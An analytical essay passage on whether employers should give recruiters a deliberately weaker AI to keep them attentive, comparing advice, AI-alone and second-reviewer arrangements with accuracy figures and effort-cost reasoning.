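Dell'Acqua proposes giving people a less accurate AI so that they pay more attention. The proposal rests on a borderline result among recruiters, and it has to be weighed against arrangements that keep the better AI. The table compares three of these arrangements for a recruiter who is right 72.3% of the time alone.

| How the employer uses the AI | With the 75% AI | With the 85% AI |
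|---|---|---|
| Advice, as in Dell'Acqua's experiment | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| The AI decides alone | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| A second, equally good recruiter settles disagreements | 82.3% | 86.3% |

The last row comes from Berger and colleagues' formula and assumes that everyone's errors are unrelated, so real results would probably be lower. The second recruiter would have to judge 39% of applicants with the weaker AI and 34% with the stronger one. Under this rule, a better AI always helps, because neither recruiter sees its answer and so neither can put in less effort because of it. The weaker AI's one-point advantage under plain advice is small compared with the differences in the other two rows.

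Agarwal and colleagues offer a more general test. Weakening an AI amounts to giving people less precise information. If an AI gives 42 of 100 statements a 24% chance of being true and the other 58 an 81% chance, Agarwal and colleagues' estimates imply that people who see those probabilities would judge about 76% of the statements correctly. If the AI instead showed the average, 57%, for every statement, people would judge only 64% correctly.

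Blurring helps only if V curves the other way, so that people do better with the average than with the separate probabilities. This could happen if confident advice made them stop working almost entirely. In the fact-checking experiment, the loss of effort was too small for that. An employer could measure V for its own staff before deciding to blur the AI's advice.

The best argument for a weaker AI is that people need a smaller reward to make checking its advice worthwhile. If a check takes effort that someone values at $1 and always catches an error, it is worth making on a typical case when a correct decision earns more than $4 with the 75% AI, or about $6.70 with the 85% AI. But the weaker AI also makes ten more mistakes in every 100 cases, which people have to catch. Adding test cases with planted mistakes, as airports do with images of threats, might keep people alert without making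 the advice worse on real cases.

Changing what the AI is good at may be more useful. In an interview with MIT IDE, MIT's research initiative on the digital economy, a researcher suggested training AI systems to focus on information that people overlook. Such an AI might be less accurate by itself than one trained only for accuracy, but its evidence would overlap less with the person's, so there would be less to double-count.
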